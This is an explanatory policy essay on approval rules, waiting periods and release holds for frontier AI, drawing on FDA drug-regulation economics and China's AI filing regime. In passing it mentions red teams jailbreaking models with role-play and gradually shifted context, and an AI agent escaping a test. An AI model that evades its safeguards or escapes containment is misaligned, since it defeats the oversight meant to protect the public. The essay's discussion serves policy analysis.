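# Approval Requirements and Waiting Periods for AI Releases: Costs, Justifications and the Alternative of Targeted Holds

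## What approval rules, waiting periods and release holds are

Approval rules, waiting periods and release holds are ways of delaying or stopping the release of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. They mostly concern frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, such as the newest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Release means making a model available outside the company that built it, whether to a few chosen customers or to everyone. An approval rule bars release until a named body approves it, and a waiting period delays release for a fixed time. A release hold stops the release of a particular model because of something learned about it.

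People who work on AI policy disagree mainly about whether powerful models should be held back by default. Some want every powerful model kept off the market until someone has approved it or a set time has passed. Others would let developers release a model unless someone shows that it poses a specific danger.

### From training to release

A developer first trains a frontier model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine what it does) on a vast body of data. This training run takes months and ties up a large share of the company's computing power (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). The developer then trains the model further on feedback and sample answers, partly so that it refuses dangerous requests, and then tests it. Most of this testing still happens inside the companies, according to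 Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). Testers send the model harmful requests to see whether it refuses, and "red teams" try to trick it past its safeguards with role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questions.

A company can start using its own model internally well before any customer sees it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the most advanced systems are often used internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on releases.

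Under staged access, a small vetted group gets a model first and the public gets it later. Many developers keep their models on their own servers and let customers send requests. Others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company that hosts its model can add safeguards, cut off some customers or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall the downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

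Rules can apply at any of these points. Belfield sketches a regime that starts before training. Developers would notify the government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps in time need a regulator's approval to begin, as companies do for rocket launches. After training, at what he calls the release gate, a regulator would use independent tests to decide whether to authorise the model, and could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training. Action is also possible after launch. In the cycle that Ziosi and colleagues describe, the developer reassesses the risk after each new safeguard and, if it is still unacceptable, adds more safeguards, halts the release or recalls the model.

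A rule about release does not cover internal use, so it does nothing to stop thieves from copying a model from the developer's servers, or an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) from breaking out of a test. Staged access counts as release because vetted customers are outside the company, so anyone drafting a rule has to specify whether it keeps out these first customers or only the general public.

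### Four kinds of rule

Under an approval requirement, a developer may not release a covered model until a named body approves it. For example, a law might bar anyone from selling a model above a certain size until a federal agency has licensed it. The body could be a regulator, but some proposals give the decision to rival developers. The developer bears the burden of proof and might have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific setting. Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for writing safety cases about frontier AI are immature, and warn that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

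A waiting period is a fixed time that must pass before release, regardless of what is known about the model. For example, every covered model might have to wait 60 days after its developer finishes testing. Nobody has to examine the model during that period, but software companies might use the time to fix weaknesses that the model could exploit.

A review window is a fixed period before release in which a reviewer may test a model. For example, a government laboratory might get access 30 days before the launch date. The window's effect depends on the default rule, which determines what happens if the reviewer has not decided by the deadline. If the developer may then release the model, a slow or short-staffed reviewer cannot delay the launch beyond day 30. If the developer must keep waiting, the window is in effect an approval requirement with a target date.

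A targeted release hold stops the release of one model because of evidence or a finding about that model. For example, if testers find that a new model can break into company networks without human help, the developer may not release it until it has dealt with the problem, while all other models ship on schedule. The burden of proof lies with whoever wants the hold. Because holds depend on evidence, a policy of targeted holds usually needs some testing before release, and a legislator can combine it with a review window.

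### Six questions about any rule

These labels settle less than they seem to, because two approval requirements can differ more from each other than either does from a review window. Six questions bring out the differences:

1. Which models does the rule cover?
2. Who decides: a regulator, a minister, a court, competitors or the developer itself?
3. What triggers a stop? It may be the mere existence of a new model, a test result, an incident or an official's judgement.
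4. How long does the stop last, and can anyone extend it?
5. What happens if nobody decides?
6. Who can appeal, and to whom?

A "universal" rule applies to every covered model whatever the evidence about it, but most proposals cover only the models of a few large developers. They usually do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. Belfield described 10^26 operations as the emerging standard in 2024, about five times the figure he gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. He concedes that regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but governments often learn of a model's capabilities only after training or even after release, whereas a developer knows the size of a training run in advance. He estimates that regulators could concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest companies in the world.

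That estimate rests on his assumption that progress keeps depending on ever larger training runs. If developers learn to build equally capable models with much less computing, some of them will fall below a computing threshold. The number of companies is also a poor guide to the number of delays. Belfield expected each of the few capable companies to carry out a frontier run only once or twice a year, but a developer can continue training a finished model and release the result under a new version number. The burden of a universal rule therefore depends heavily on whether each version counts as a new model.

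Some countries have no such rule at the point of release. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how British governments left AI to existing regulators, who dealt with its use in areas such as hiring and medicine. The paper proposes a new regulator, but only for the most advanced AI development.

### CAISI, the American testing body

The US government's main tester of frontier models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its current name matches a late September 2026 executive order in which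 President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, the two terms cover the same technologies, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

None of the duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives the center the power to approve or block a release. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It also helps write guidelines and voluntary standards, compares American systems with foreign ones, and looks for backdoors in systems from adversary countries. It coordinates testing methods with the defence and intelligence agencies, and represents American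 interests against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome.

In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI that let it test their models before public release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The center also assesses foreign models, such as GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

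In late 2026 the center had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' November story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, told the AP that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. This fits an October report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior officials would move to the White House, which Reuters relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. NIST has still issued guidance under the center's new name on how to prepare for incidents during training and evaluation, but outsiders seem to have lost access to the test results. They also could not see the terms of the testing, because the White House finalised a voluntary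 framework for it in August but had not released the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

### False holds and missed dangers

Whoever decides on a release can make two kinds of error. A false hold is the delay or blocking of a safe model, and a missed danger is the release of a dangerous one. The natural unit of delay is the release-day, which is one model kept from its users for one day.

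A reviewer never observes danger directly and has to estimate its probability from test results. Suppose the reviewer puts the chance that a model is dangerous at *q* after all the tests. Let *M* be the harm from a missed danger and *H* the harm from a false hold. Releasing the model then has an expected harm of *q* × *M*, and holding it has an expected harm of (1 − *q*) × *H*, so holding is the better choice when *q* is greater than *H* / (*H* + *M*). Two reviewers who agree completely about the evidence can therefore disagree about the release. One who considers a missed danger 99 times as bad as a false hold should stop any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, while one who considers it four times as bad should let models through until the chance reaches 20%.

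Making a rule stricter means lowering that cut-off, so the reviewer blocks more dangerous models but also more safe ones that look worrying. Better tests can reduce both the number of dangerous models missed and the number of safe ones blocked, but changing the cut-off on the same tests reduces one only by increasing the other. A waiting period applies regardless of *q*. It delays every safe model for the full time, and a dangerous one is still released at the end unless someone has used the time to discover the danger or prepare for it.

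Current tests can make a model seem safer or more dangerous than it is. Ziosi and colleagues report that red teams regularly fail to find a model's faults before release. One reason, which Business Standard describes, is that a model may answer the first question properly and give harmful information only after the user has gradually changed the context.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also tests models before launch, ran into a different limit in December 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network and its hardest cyberattack test yet. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it, the newer one in just over five hours without human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Once a model has passed the hardest available test,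 testers cannot tell how much further its abilities go, so they are more likely to miss a danger.

The same experiment could also lead to a false hold. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. The result therefore shows what the bare model can do, which may be much more than a customer could get from the released product. CAISI's tests on models without safeguards have the same limitation. The size of the gap depends on how well the safeguards work, and there is reason to doubt them. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants made more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other companies.

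### Justifications and costs

Supporters of approval requirements and waiting periods rely mainly on these reasons:

- Nobody can undo some harms, such as deaths from a weapon that a model helped to build or the spread of a dangerous open-weight model, so a remedy after release may come too late.
- Developers gain from launching before their competitors, while other people bear much of the damage if a launch goes wrong.
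- A delay gives defenders time to repair weak systems, and they may need it, since AISI saw no evidence in December 2026 that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow.
- A rule that applies to every covered model treats developers equally and leaves officials less room to single one out.

Critics point to the costs:

- Users go without the model, whether they wanted it for medical research or for routine programming, for as long as the delay lasts.
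- The developer loses revenue from an expensive product that newer models may soon overtake.
- Rivals that the rule does not bind, for instance in other countries, gain ground on those that it does.
- An official who can grant or withhold permission can use that power to extract favours or punish critics.
- Large companies can absorb paperwork and waiting more easily than newcomers can, although Belfield expects compliance to cost only a small fraction of what it takes to develop a frontier model.

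## Drug and device approval: the evidence on costs and benefits

Nobody can yet measure what an approval requirement for frontier models would cost or prevent, but medicine has a long record of such rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has screened new drugs before sale since 1938, and Congress has changed the requirements in ways that let economists compare the effects of different rules. Advocates of licensing AI models often cite the FDA as a precedent, and Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, has compared AI review to drug review.

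### How a drug reaches the market

A company with a promising compound first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials, which may begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. The FDA can stop a trial or order changes to it at any point if it judges the drug unsafe or ineffective.

Human trials usually run in three phases. In the first, a few dozen volunteers take the drug so that researchers can find a dose people tolerate. In the second, a few hundred patients take it, which gives an early idea of whether it works. In the third, often with thousands of patients, researchers randomly assign people to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. They compare the groups on an outcome they chose in advance, called the endpoint. For a cancer drug, the endpoint might be how long patients live.

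The company then files a new drug application, and FDA staff decide whether the evidence shows that the drug is safe and effective for the proposed use. After approval, the company may advertise only the effects it has demonstrated to the agency, although doctors can prescribe the drug for other purposes. The FDA keeps collecting reports of side effects after launch.

American drug law therefore already combines several of the rules that people propose for AI. Human trials can begin after a 30-day review unless the FDA objects, and an order to stop a trial is a targeted hold. Only selling a drug requires explicit approval.

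Until 1962, the rule for selling a new drug also worked more like a review window. According to economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug, and could do so only if the company had not shown it to be safe. If the agency did nothing, the drug went on sale. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 removed the time limit, so a drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it. They also required companies to show that a drug works, and gave the FDA control over how companies test drugs on people.

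The amendments began as a measure against waste. Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings, which started in 1959, dealt largely with drugs of doubtful value that companies promoted heavily and sold at high prices. Peltzman doubts that Congress would have acted without thalidomide, which caused birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law because its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for more data. But some American doctors had received the drug for experimental use under light supervision. The review window had therefore worked, and the gap was in what companies could do before release, for which the nearest equivalent in AI is internal use.

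### Fewer new drugs after 1962

New chemical entities are drugs with a single formula that nobody has sold before, and they include almost all the important breakthroughs. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 of them a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. New combinations and duplicates of existing drugs fell even more steeply, from 298 a year to 94.

The fall does not by itself show that the law was responsible, since the number of new entities had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman therefore built a model of how many drugs companies would have introduced without them. He fitted this equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

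*n* = *a* + *bX* + *cP* − *kN*

Here *n* is the number of new entities in a year, *X* the size of the prescription market about two years earlier, *P* spending on doctors at that time, and *N* the number of entities already introduced. The idea is that a growing market makes companies want more drugs to sell, and that each year they close a fraction *k* of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. The estimate of *k* was 0.67, or about two-thirds. The equation explained 80% of the variation before 1962, including the slump after 1959. Projected forward, it gave 41 new entities a year, about 25 more than companies introduced.

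Two other comparisons supported the same conclusion. Peltzman fitted a similar equation to 42 categories of drug in 1960–62. It predicted that later introductions would be about 106% of their level in those years, but the actual figure was 43%. He also compared the United States with Britain, which the American law did not cover. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new entities as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71. This comparison probably understates the law's effect, because British companies that hoped to sell in America had to take the American rules into account too.

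Fewer new drugs might still be good for patients if the missing ones were useless. To find out, Peltzman compared the money the amendments saved with the benefits they prevented. Suppose patients buy 100 packs of a drug at $10 each because of exaggerated advertising, but would buy only 60 if they knew how well it worked. If the other 40 packs, which cost $400, are worth only $250 to them, the exaggeration has cost them $150. A regulator that corrects the claim at the start saves them that money. The prevented benefits are those of good drugs that never reach patients because testing costs too much.

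Peltzman could not observe how much people were deceived, so he inferred it from demand. If advertising had often fooled buyers before 1962, demand for drugs introduced then should have fallen as patients and doctors gained experience with them, relative to demand for drugs introduced after 1962. He tried to choose assumptions that favoured the amendments, such as that buyers after 1962 knew a drug's true value from its first day on sale. He still found that the lost benefits of effective drugs greatly exceeded the waste avoided on ineffective ones. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10% on all drug purchases, and the conclusion held when he used expert ratings of the drugs instead of market demand.

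These results soon drew criticism, including a comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in the same journal. According to a 1977 essay on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attempts to measure the costs and benefits of drug regulation met an "exceedingly chilly" reception from the policy community. The essay's author conceded that the answer depends on values that people may not share and that are hard to quantify.

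There are at least three reasons for caution about the 5 to 10% figure. It leaves out any injuries that the stricter trials prevented, because Peltzman treated safety in a separate study. His method also attributes to the law every change after 1962 that his equation cannot explain, and the equation is based on only 15 years of data. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the law. The comparison with Britain does less to rule this out than it seems to, because British doctors had more direct experience of thalidomide than American doctors.

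The third and more serious problem is that Peltzman assumed buyers eventually learn what a drug is worth by using it. Many patients recover without treatment, and a doctor with 20 patients can rarely tell a weak drug from a useless one. After 1962 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the drugs it had allowed onto the market on evidence of safety alone. Of more than 3,000 products, the agency eventually classed about three in ten as ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing them for years. Market demand was therefore a poor guide to whether these drugs worked, and Peltzman probably undervalued the information that the amendments produced. His finding about the number of new drugs is much more reliable than his estimate of the net loss.

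### Faster review after 1992

Thirty years after the amendments, Congress tried to shorten the wait without lowering the standard. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees with their applications, and in return the FDA commits to target dates for its decisions. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or within six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008). The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, a saving of roughly 425 release-days per drug. If the FDA misses a target, the company still cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

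Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the value of the change. They estimated that producers gained $7 to $11 billion and consumers $7 to $20 billion, and that the total gain from faster access was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 extra years of life. They estimated the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 life-years, so even the lowest estimate of the gain is two and a half times the highest estimate of the loss.

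The second figure is an upper limit because Philipson and colleagues blamed faster review for every withdrawal and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. However, it does not count harm from drugs that stayed on sale, some of which may also have been reviewed too hastily. The life-years gained were converted from dollars, so they depend on how well sales reflect a drug's medical value, which was also the weak point in Peltzman's work. The margin is narrower in a 2007 summary by Philipson and Sun, which used an earlier version of the estimates. It put the gain at $18 to $31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at most at $5.6 to $16.6 billion, so the lowest gain and the highest cost leave a net gain of $1.4 billion.

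Both papers concern faster review under the same standard of proof, and they provide no evidence for abolishing review. They suggest that some of the delay under an approval rule comes from understaffing, because the fees sped up review by paying for more reviewers.

Faster approval may also cause safety problems that withdrawals do not capture. A 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a target date had more safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA rejected the finding, and Carpenter admitted mistakes in the data but stood by the conclusion. After his corrections, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study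 still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm*.

Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Chance would seldom produce such a gap, but the two groups may have differed from the start. Reviewers settle easy cases early and tend to have doubtful ones left as the deadline approaches, so the drugs approved in the last weeks could be riskier even if nobody hurries. A 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and three other colleagues drew similar objections. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, argue that it omitted obvious confounding variables and that its data contained several clear errors. The evidence justifies concern that the AI bills that set deadlines would cause a pile-up of hurried decisions, but it does not show how large the effect would be.

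### How strict the standard should be

Regulators also have to decide how much evidence to require. A drug trial normally succeeds only if a useless drug would produce a result that good less than 2.5% of the time. This threshold limits approvals of drugs that do not work, but it makes trials of drugs that do work more likely to fail.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* which approval threshold, meaning the chance that a useless drug passes, would do the least expected harm for each disease. Their reasoning resembles the calculation for false holds and missed dangers. The worse it is to go without a good drug, compared with taking a bad one, the more lenient the test should be. They took the severity of each disease from a large American study of disease burden. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy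 in their analysis, the best threshold was 27.9%. Out of 1,000 useless drugs, 279 would pass, instead of 25 under the usual 2.5% threshold, but fewer effective drugs would fail. For prostate cancer, which kills a smaller share of patients, the usual threshold was too lenient.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) later published a fuller version under the same title. The approach makes the trade-off explicit, but it depends on numbers that people can dispute, such as the chance that a candidate drug works before testing. A lenient threshold might also lead companies to submit different drugs, since weak ones would have a better chance of approval. The FDA has since published draft guidance on using Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with earlier evidence, to judge whether a drug is safe and effective. This is a narrower step than choosing a different threshold for each disease.

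Critics of the agency use the pancreatic cancer figure to argue that it delays too much. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, attributes the delay to incentives. When the FDA approves a bad drug, newspapers can name the victims, but when it holds up a good one, the people who die are in "an invisible graveyard". An AI regulator could face the same pressure, because nobody will write about the research that a delayed model would have sped up. The prostate cancer result counts against the broader complaint, however, because an agency that always erred towards delay would not have a standard that is too loose for some diseases.

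### Lighter review for medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most devices in the lowest class, such as bandages, can be sold without review. Most in the middle class need clearance, which a company usually gets by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The riskiest, such as pacemakers, generally need full approval based on evidence of safety and effectiveness. The agency sometimes moves a whole type of device into a lower class.

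In *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Parker Rogers compared device types that the FDA had moved to lighter regulation with similar types that it had not. After the FDA loosened regulation, companies developed more and better new products, and the gains were especially large among small and inexperienced companies. More companies entered the market, and the prices of procedures that used the devices fell. Serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not measurably increase, and for some types the rate of adverse events fell.

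Rogers suggests that companies took more care because they had become easier to sue. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2008, full federal approval has shielded device makers from many claims under state law, while clearance protects them much less. If he is right, lighter review worked partly because the courts took over some of the regulator's job. That would matter for AI, where it is still unclear when a developer must pay for harm a user causes with its model.

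His results provide little evidence about products that no regulator has examined. The FDA chose which device types to move, presumably those whose risks it understood after years of experience. The closest analogue in AI would be a rule that starts strict and loosens for kinds of models with a good record, rather than never reviewing them.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Carpenter, whose deadline study made him a prominent critic of rushed approvals, examined whether the FDA's method would suit AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), written with Carson Ezell. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results, and conclude that simply copying it would suit frontier models poorly. Officials would struggle to define the regulated product, nobody can attach reliable probabilities to the harms, risks can spread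 from one person or system to another, and many companies contribute to a finished AI product. They recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests, but do not permanently rule out approval regulation.

The first difficulty in applying drug approval to AI is that a drug has a defined use, while a frontier model has thousands. FDA reviewers can ask whether a pill lowers blood pressure in adults with hypertension and weigh its side effects against that benefit. There is no obvious way to weigh the benefit of a model helping a biologist against the risk of it helping a poisoner. The FDA does well enough with AI when the use is narrow. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) notes that the agency had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI or machine learning. Each had a medical purpose that reviewers could test.

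A trial also measures harm to the patients who take the drug. The worst harms from a general model would come from a few malicious users and fall on other people, and sampling cannot easily detect misuse that rare. If researchers observe 3,000 users and see no catastrophic misuse, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require observing 3 million users with no such misuse, and at that rate a model with 100 million users could still produce 100 cases. Malicious users also adapt, unlike a drug's side effects, and someone who wants a weapon will keep rephrasing the question. Testers therefore measure what a model can do and then guess how much harm will result, and experts have no agreed method for making that guess.

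A cancer patient who takes a risky drug has accepted the risk for the sake of a possible cure, while the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack never chose to use the model. The case for stopping a dangerous product before release is therefore stronger for AI than for most drugs, even though the evidence for making that decision is weaker. It is strongest for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them after release the way a drug company can recall a batch of pills.

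A drug's formula stays the same for decades, so a ten-month review is a small part of its useful life. Developers replace or retrain AI models so often that the same ten months could take up most of a model's time at the frontier. Regulators would also have to decide whether the old approval covered each new version. Regulators in other fields have partial solutions. Since 2022 the FDA has had explicit power to approve a plan for future changes along with an AI-based device, so the company can make those changes without a new application. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design separately from the factory that makes copies of it. Both methods work when people can predict what a change will do, but developers often learn how a new training run has changed a model only by testing it.

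Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, are more optimistic about the FDA as a model, although they concede that nobody discovers an AI system the way chemists discover a drug. They favor the agency's involvement at every stage, from early research to monitoring after launch, because it makes new dangers less likely to first appear after approval. In their version, developers would need permission before training a model, releasing its weights or selling access to it. They expect American courts to accept such a system if Congress authorizes it and developers get proper procedural protection. Their main worry is that normal administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. They answer that an approval scheme for AI would "necessarily" be more agile than its predecessors, but this only states a requirement, without giving a reason to expect that the scheme would meet it.

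Salvador also supports serious consideration of approval but says that other work has to come first. He treats three recommendations as urgent and says that governments should seriously pursue four more before they apply approval rules to frontier models. Supporters and sceptics of approval both think that regulators are not ready to make these decisions well.

### What approval gave medicine

The FDA's requirements have benefits that studies of lost drugs mostly miss. A company that wants to sell a drug has to pay for controlled trials, and the results are useful to every doctor and patient. Without the rule, few companies would have spent so much to learn that their own product did not work. Peltzman himself described the mechanism in a footnote. Independent evaluations are valuable to everyone, but a private evaluator cannot easily stop non-payers from using its results, and buyers distrust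 an evaluator paid by manufacturers. A public agency that solved this problem could in principle make people more willing to buy new drugs and so increase innovation.

His data show little sign that this happened in the 1960s. Each important new drug won about 0.1% of all prescriptions a year after its introduction, both before and after the amendments, so FDA approval does not seem to have made individual drugs more popular. Trust in medicines as a whole is harder to measure. The amendments could have prevented a general loss of confidence after thalidomide without raising the sales of any one product, and economists have no similar country without a regulator for comparison.

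Buyers of AI face a similar shortage of independent evidence. Requiring developers to submit to outside tests and publish the findings could supply some of that evidence without blocking a release. But developers might not cooperate fully if release did not depend on the results. Drug companies run expensive trials because they cannot sell the drug otherwise. They also had an existing method to build on, since medical researchers had been using randomised trials for more than a decade when Congress acted in 1962. A licensing agency for frontier models would have to make its first decisions while researchers were still working out what its tests should measure.

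## China's registration of AI services before launch

China has checked AI services before launch since 2023. A company must complete a filing with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before it offers a chatbot to the general public, and 1,245 services had done so by the end of October 2026. The official term for the procedure, *bei'an* (备案), means "putting on record". Outsiders disagree about whether the CAC only records services or in practice licenses them, which affects what other countries can learn from the case.

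### Which companies must file

China's registration duty first applied to recommendation algorithms, such as those that pick the next video in a feed. Since March 2022, companies have had to file these algorithms and carry out a security assessment if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", meaning it could sway opinion or bring people together to act. In January 2023 regulators extended the duty to software that generates text, voices, images or virtual people (Xie, Ren and Zhou of the law firm Han Kun, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 2026). The Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services followed in August 2023, nine months after the launch of ChatGPT.

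A chatbot therefore needs two filings. The company files the algorithm with the CAC's central office and the generative service with its provincial office, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The provincial office receives the service's application, but the national CAC completes the filing and publishes the list of filed services. An app that only calls a model already on the list just has to register with the local office. Once live, the app must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number. The CAC restated these rules in its November 2026 notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*.

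Whether a service must file depends on its possible influence on the public, not on computing power, which Belfield would use to select models for review. A modest chatbot may therefore have to file while a far more capable model used only inside a company does not. Foreign companies go through the same procedure. In November 2026 Yicai (第一财经) reported that Apple had completed the filing for its Apple Intelligence service on iPads and laptops.

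Article 2 of the 2023 measures limits them to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, such as a firm that gives a model only to its own staff. Selling access through a programming interface counts as providing a service, but it is less clear whether that service is public when the only customers are businesses using it in-house.

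The measures do not mention open-weight models. They regulate services, and publishing weights is not obviously a service. In practice, most large Chinese developers also run a public chatbot on the same model, and DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, is on the CAC's list. Anyone in China who downloads a model and builds a public service on it has separate duties. In December 2026 the cyber bureau of the Ministry of Public Security reminded companies that filing an underlying model does not exempt those who build on it, as National Business Daily's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026) reported. But the filing rules do not reach users abroad who download the weights, so they are weakest for open-weight releases, which cannot be undone.

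### What the CAC tests and how long it takes

Developers run most of the tests themselves and submit the results. The CAC also gets accounts and interface access so that its staff can try the model, but it has not historically asked for the weights. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, described this process in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* and said that companies spend the overwhelming majority of their testing time on political and social content.

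The 2024 version of the test standard, TC260-003, set exact pass marks. Developers had to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. From a separate set of questions that the model ought to refuse, it had to refuse at least 95%. It could refuse no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer, which kept developers from passing by making the model refuse everything. The first category of forbidden content, which included calls to overthrow the state, was anything that violated "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national virtues. Other categories covered discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. The standard also urged developers to watch for misuse such as writing malware or making biological weapons, but had no pass mark for either.

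Under the 2022 rules, a company files its algorithm within ten working days after launching the service, and the CAC has 30 working days to accept a complete application. The 2023 measures refer back to this procedure and set no separate deadline for the generative filing. In practice, the CAC has required the generative filing before launch, and companies have had to wait for an answer.

Sheehan says that in 2023 companies held models back for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first applications. The search company Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone at the end of August, about 165 days later. Invited users had access before then, and Baidu would probably have spent some of that time on improvements anyway, so the public lost at most about 165 days of access because of the rule. Sheehan describes the current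 procedure as burdensome, with many hours of staff work, but says it seldom ends in a flat refusal.

### What the numbers show

The CAC's list has grown quickly. The totals below are the CAC's own figures, taken from Cui (2025) for the first two years, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) for 2025, Digital Policy Alert (2026) for February and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) for August and October.

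| End of | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC completed about 37 national filings a month in 2025 and about 67 a month in September and October 2026. These rates do not measure how long each applicant waited, because an office that takes six months over every application can still complete 67 a month if enough companies apply. The notices also count only successful filings, so they leave out companies that the CAC turned down or that gave up.

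The figure of 1,245 is also not the number of Chinese AI models, as ABC Color points out. *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide*, an undated account by the Beijing Municipal Government, breaks down 201 models on the city's list. Developers had built 92 independently and made the other 109 by further training models already on the list. Eighty were for particular industries or fields, such as education or tourism. Very few of the 1,245 can be near the frontier. The count therefore reflects the workload of a regulator that covers every public service. An approval requirement for frontier models alone would involve far fewer cases, but each would be harder.

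### Did a filing duty turn into a licence?

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, uses China as a warning against government review of AI models before release, which the White House was then considering. He works at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. He writes that the Chinese registry was meant to be a light requirement after launch, but became a licensing system when regulators began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with core socialist values. He expects any American checkpoint to grow in the same way, because a government that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions.

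The text of the rules supports the first part of this, since a company that files ten days after launch does not need permission. But a company clearly does need permission if it holds its product for five months until the CAC accepts its papers. Sheehan, who has no evident interest in the American argument, also says that the 2023 approvals were "essentially licenses". Even the police's cyber bureau called the filing an admission procedure in its December statement, and added that it does not prove a service safe.

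However, two facts fit poorly with the account of steady drift. The procedure has become looser since 2023, and Sheehan now considers it closer to registration. Political control also came early, since the 2022 rules already singled out services by their influence on public opinion and the 2023 measures required respect for core socialist values from the start. Loesel's example mostly shows a government that wanted to control speech and built a tool to do so.

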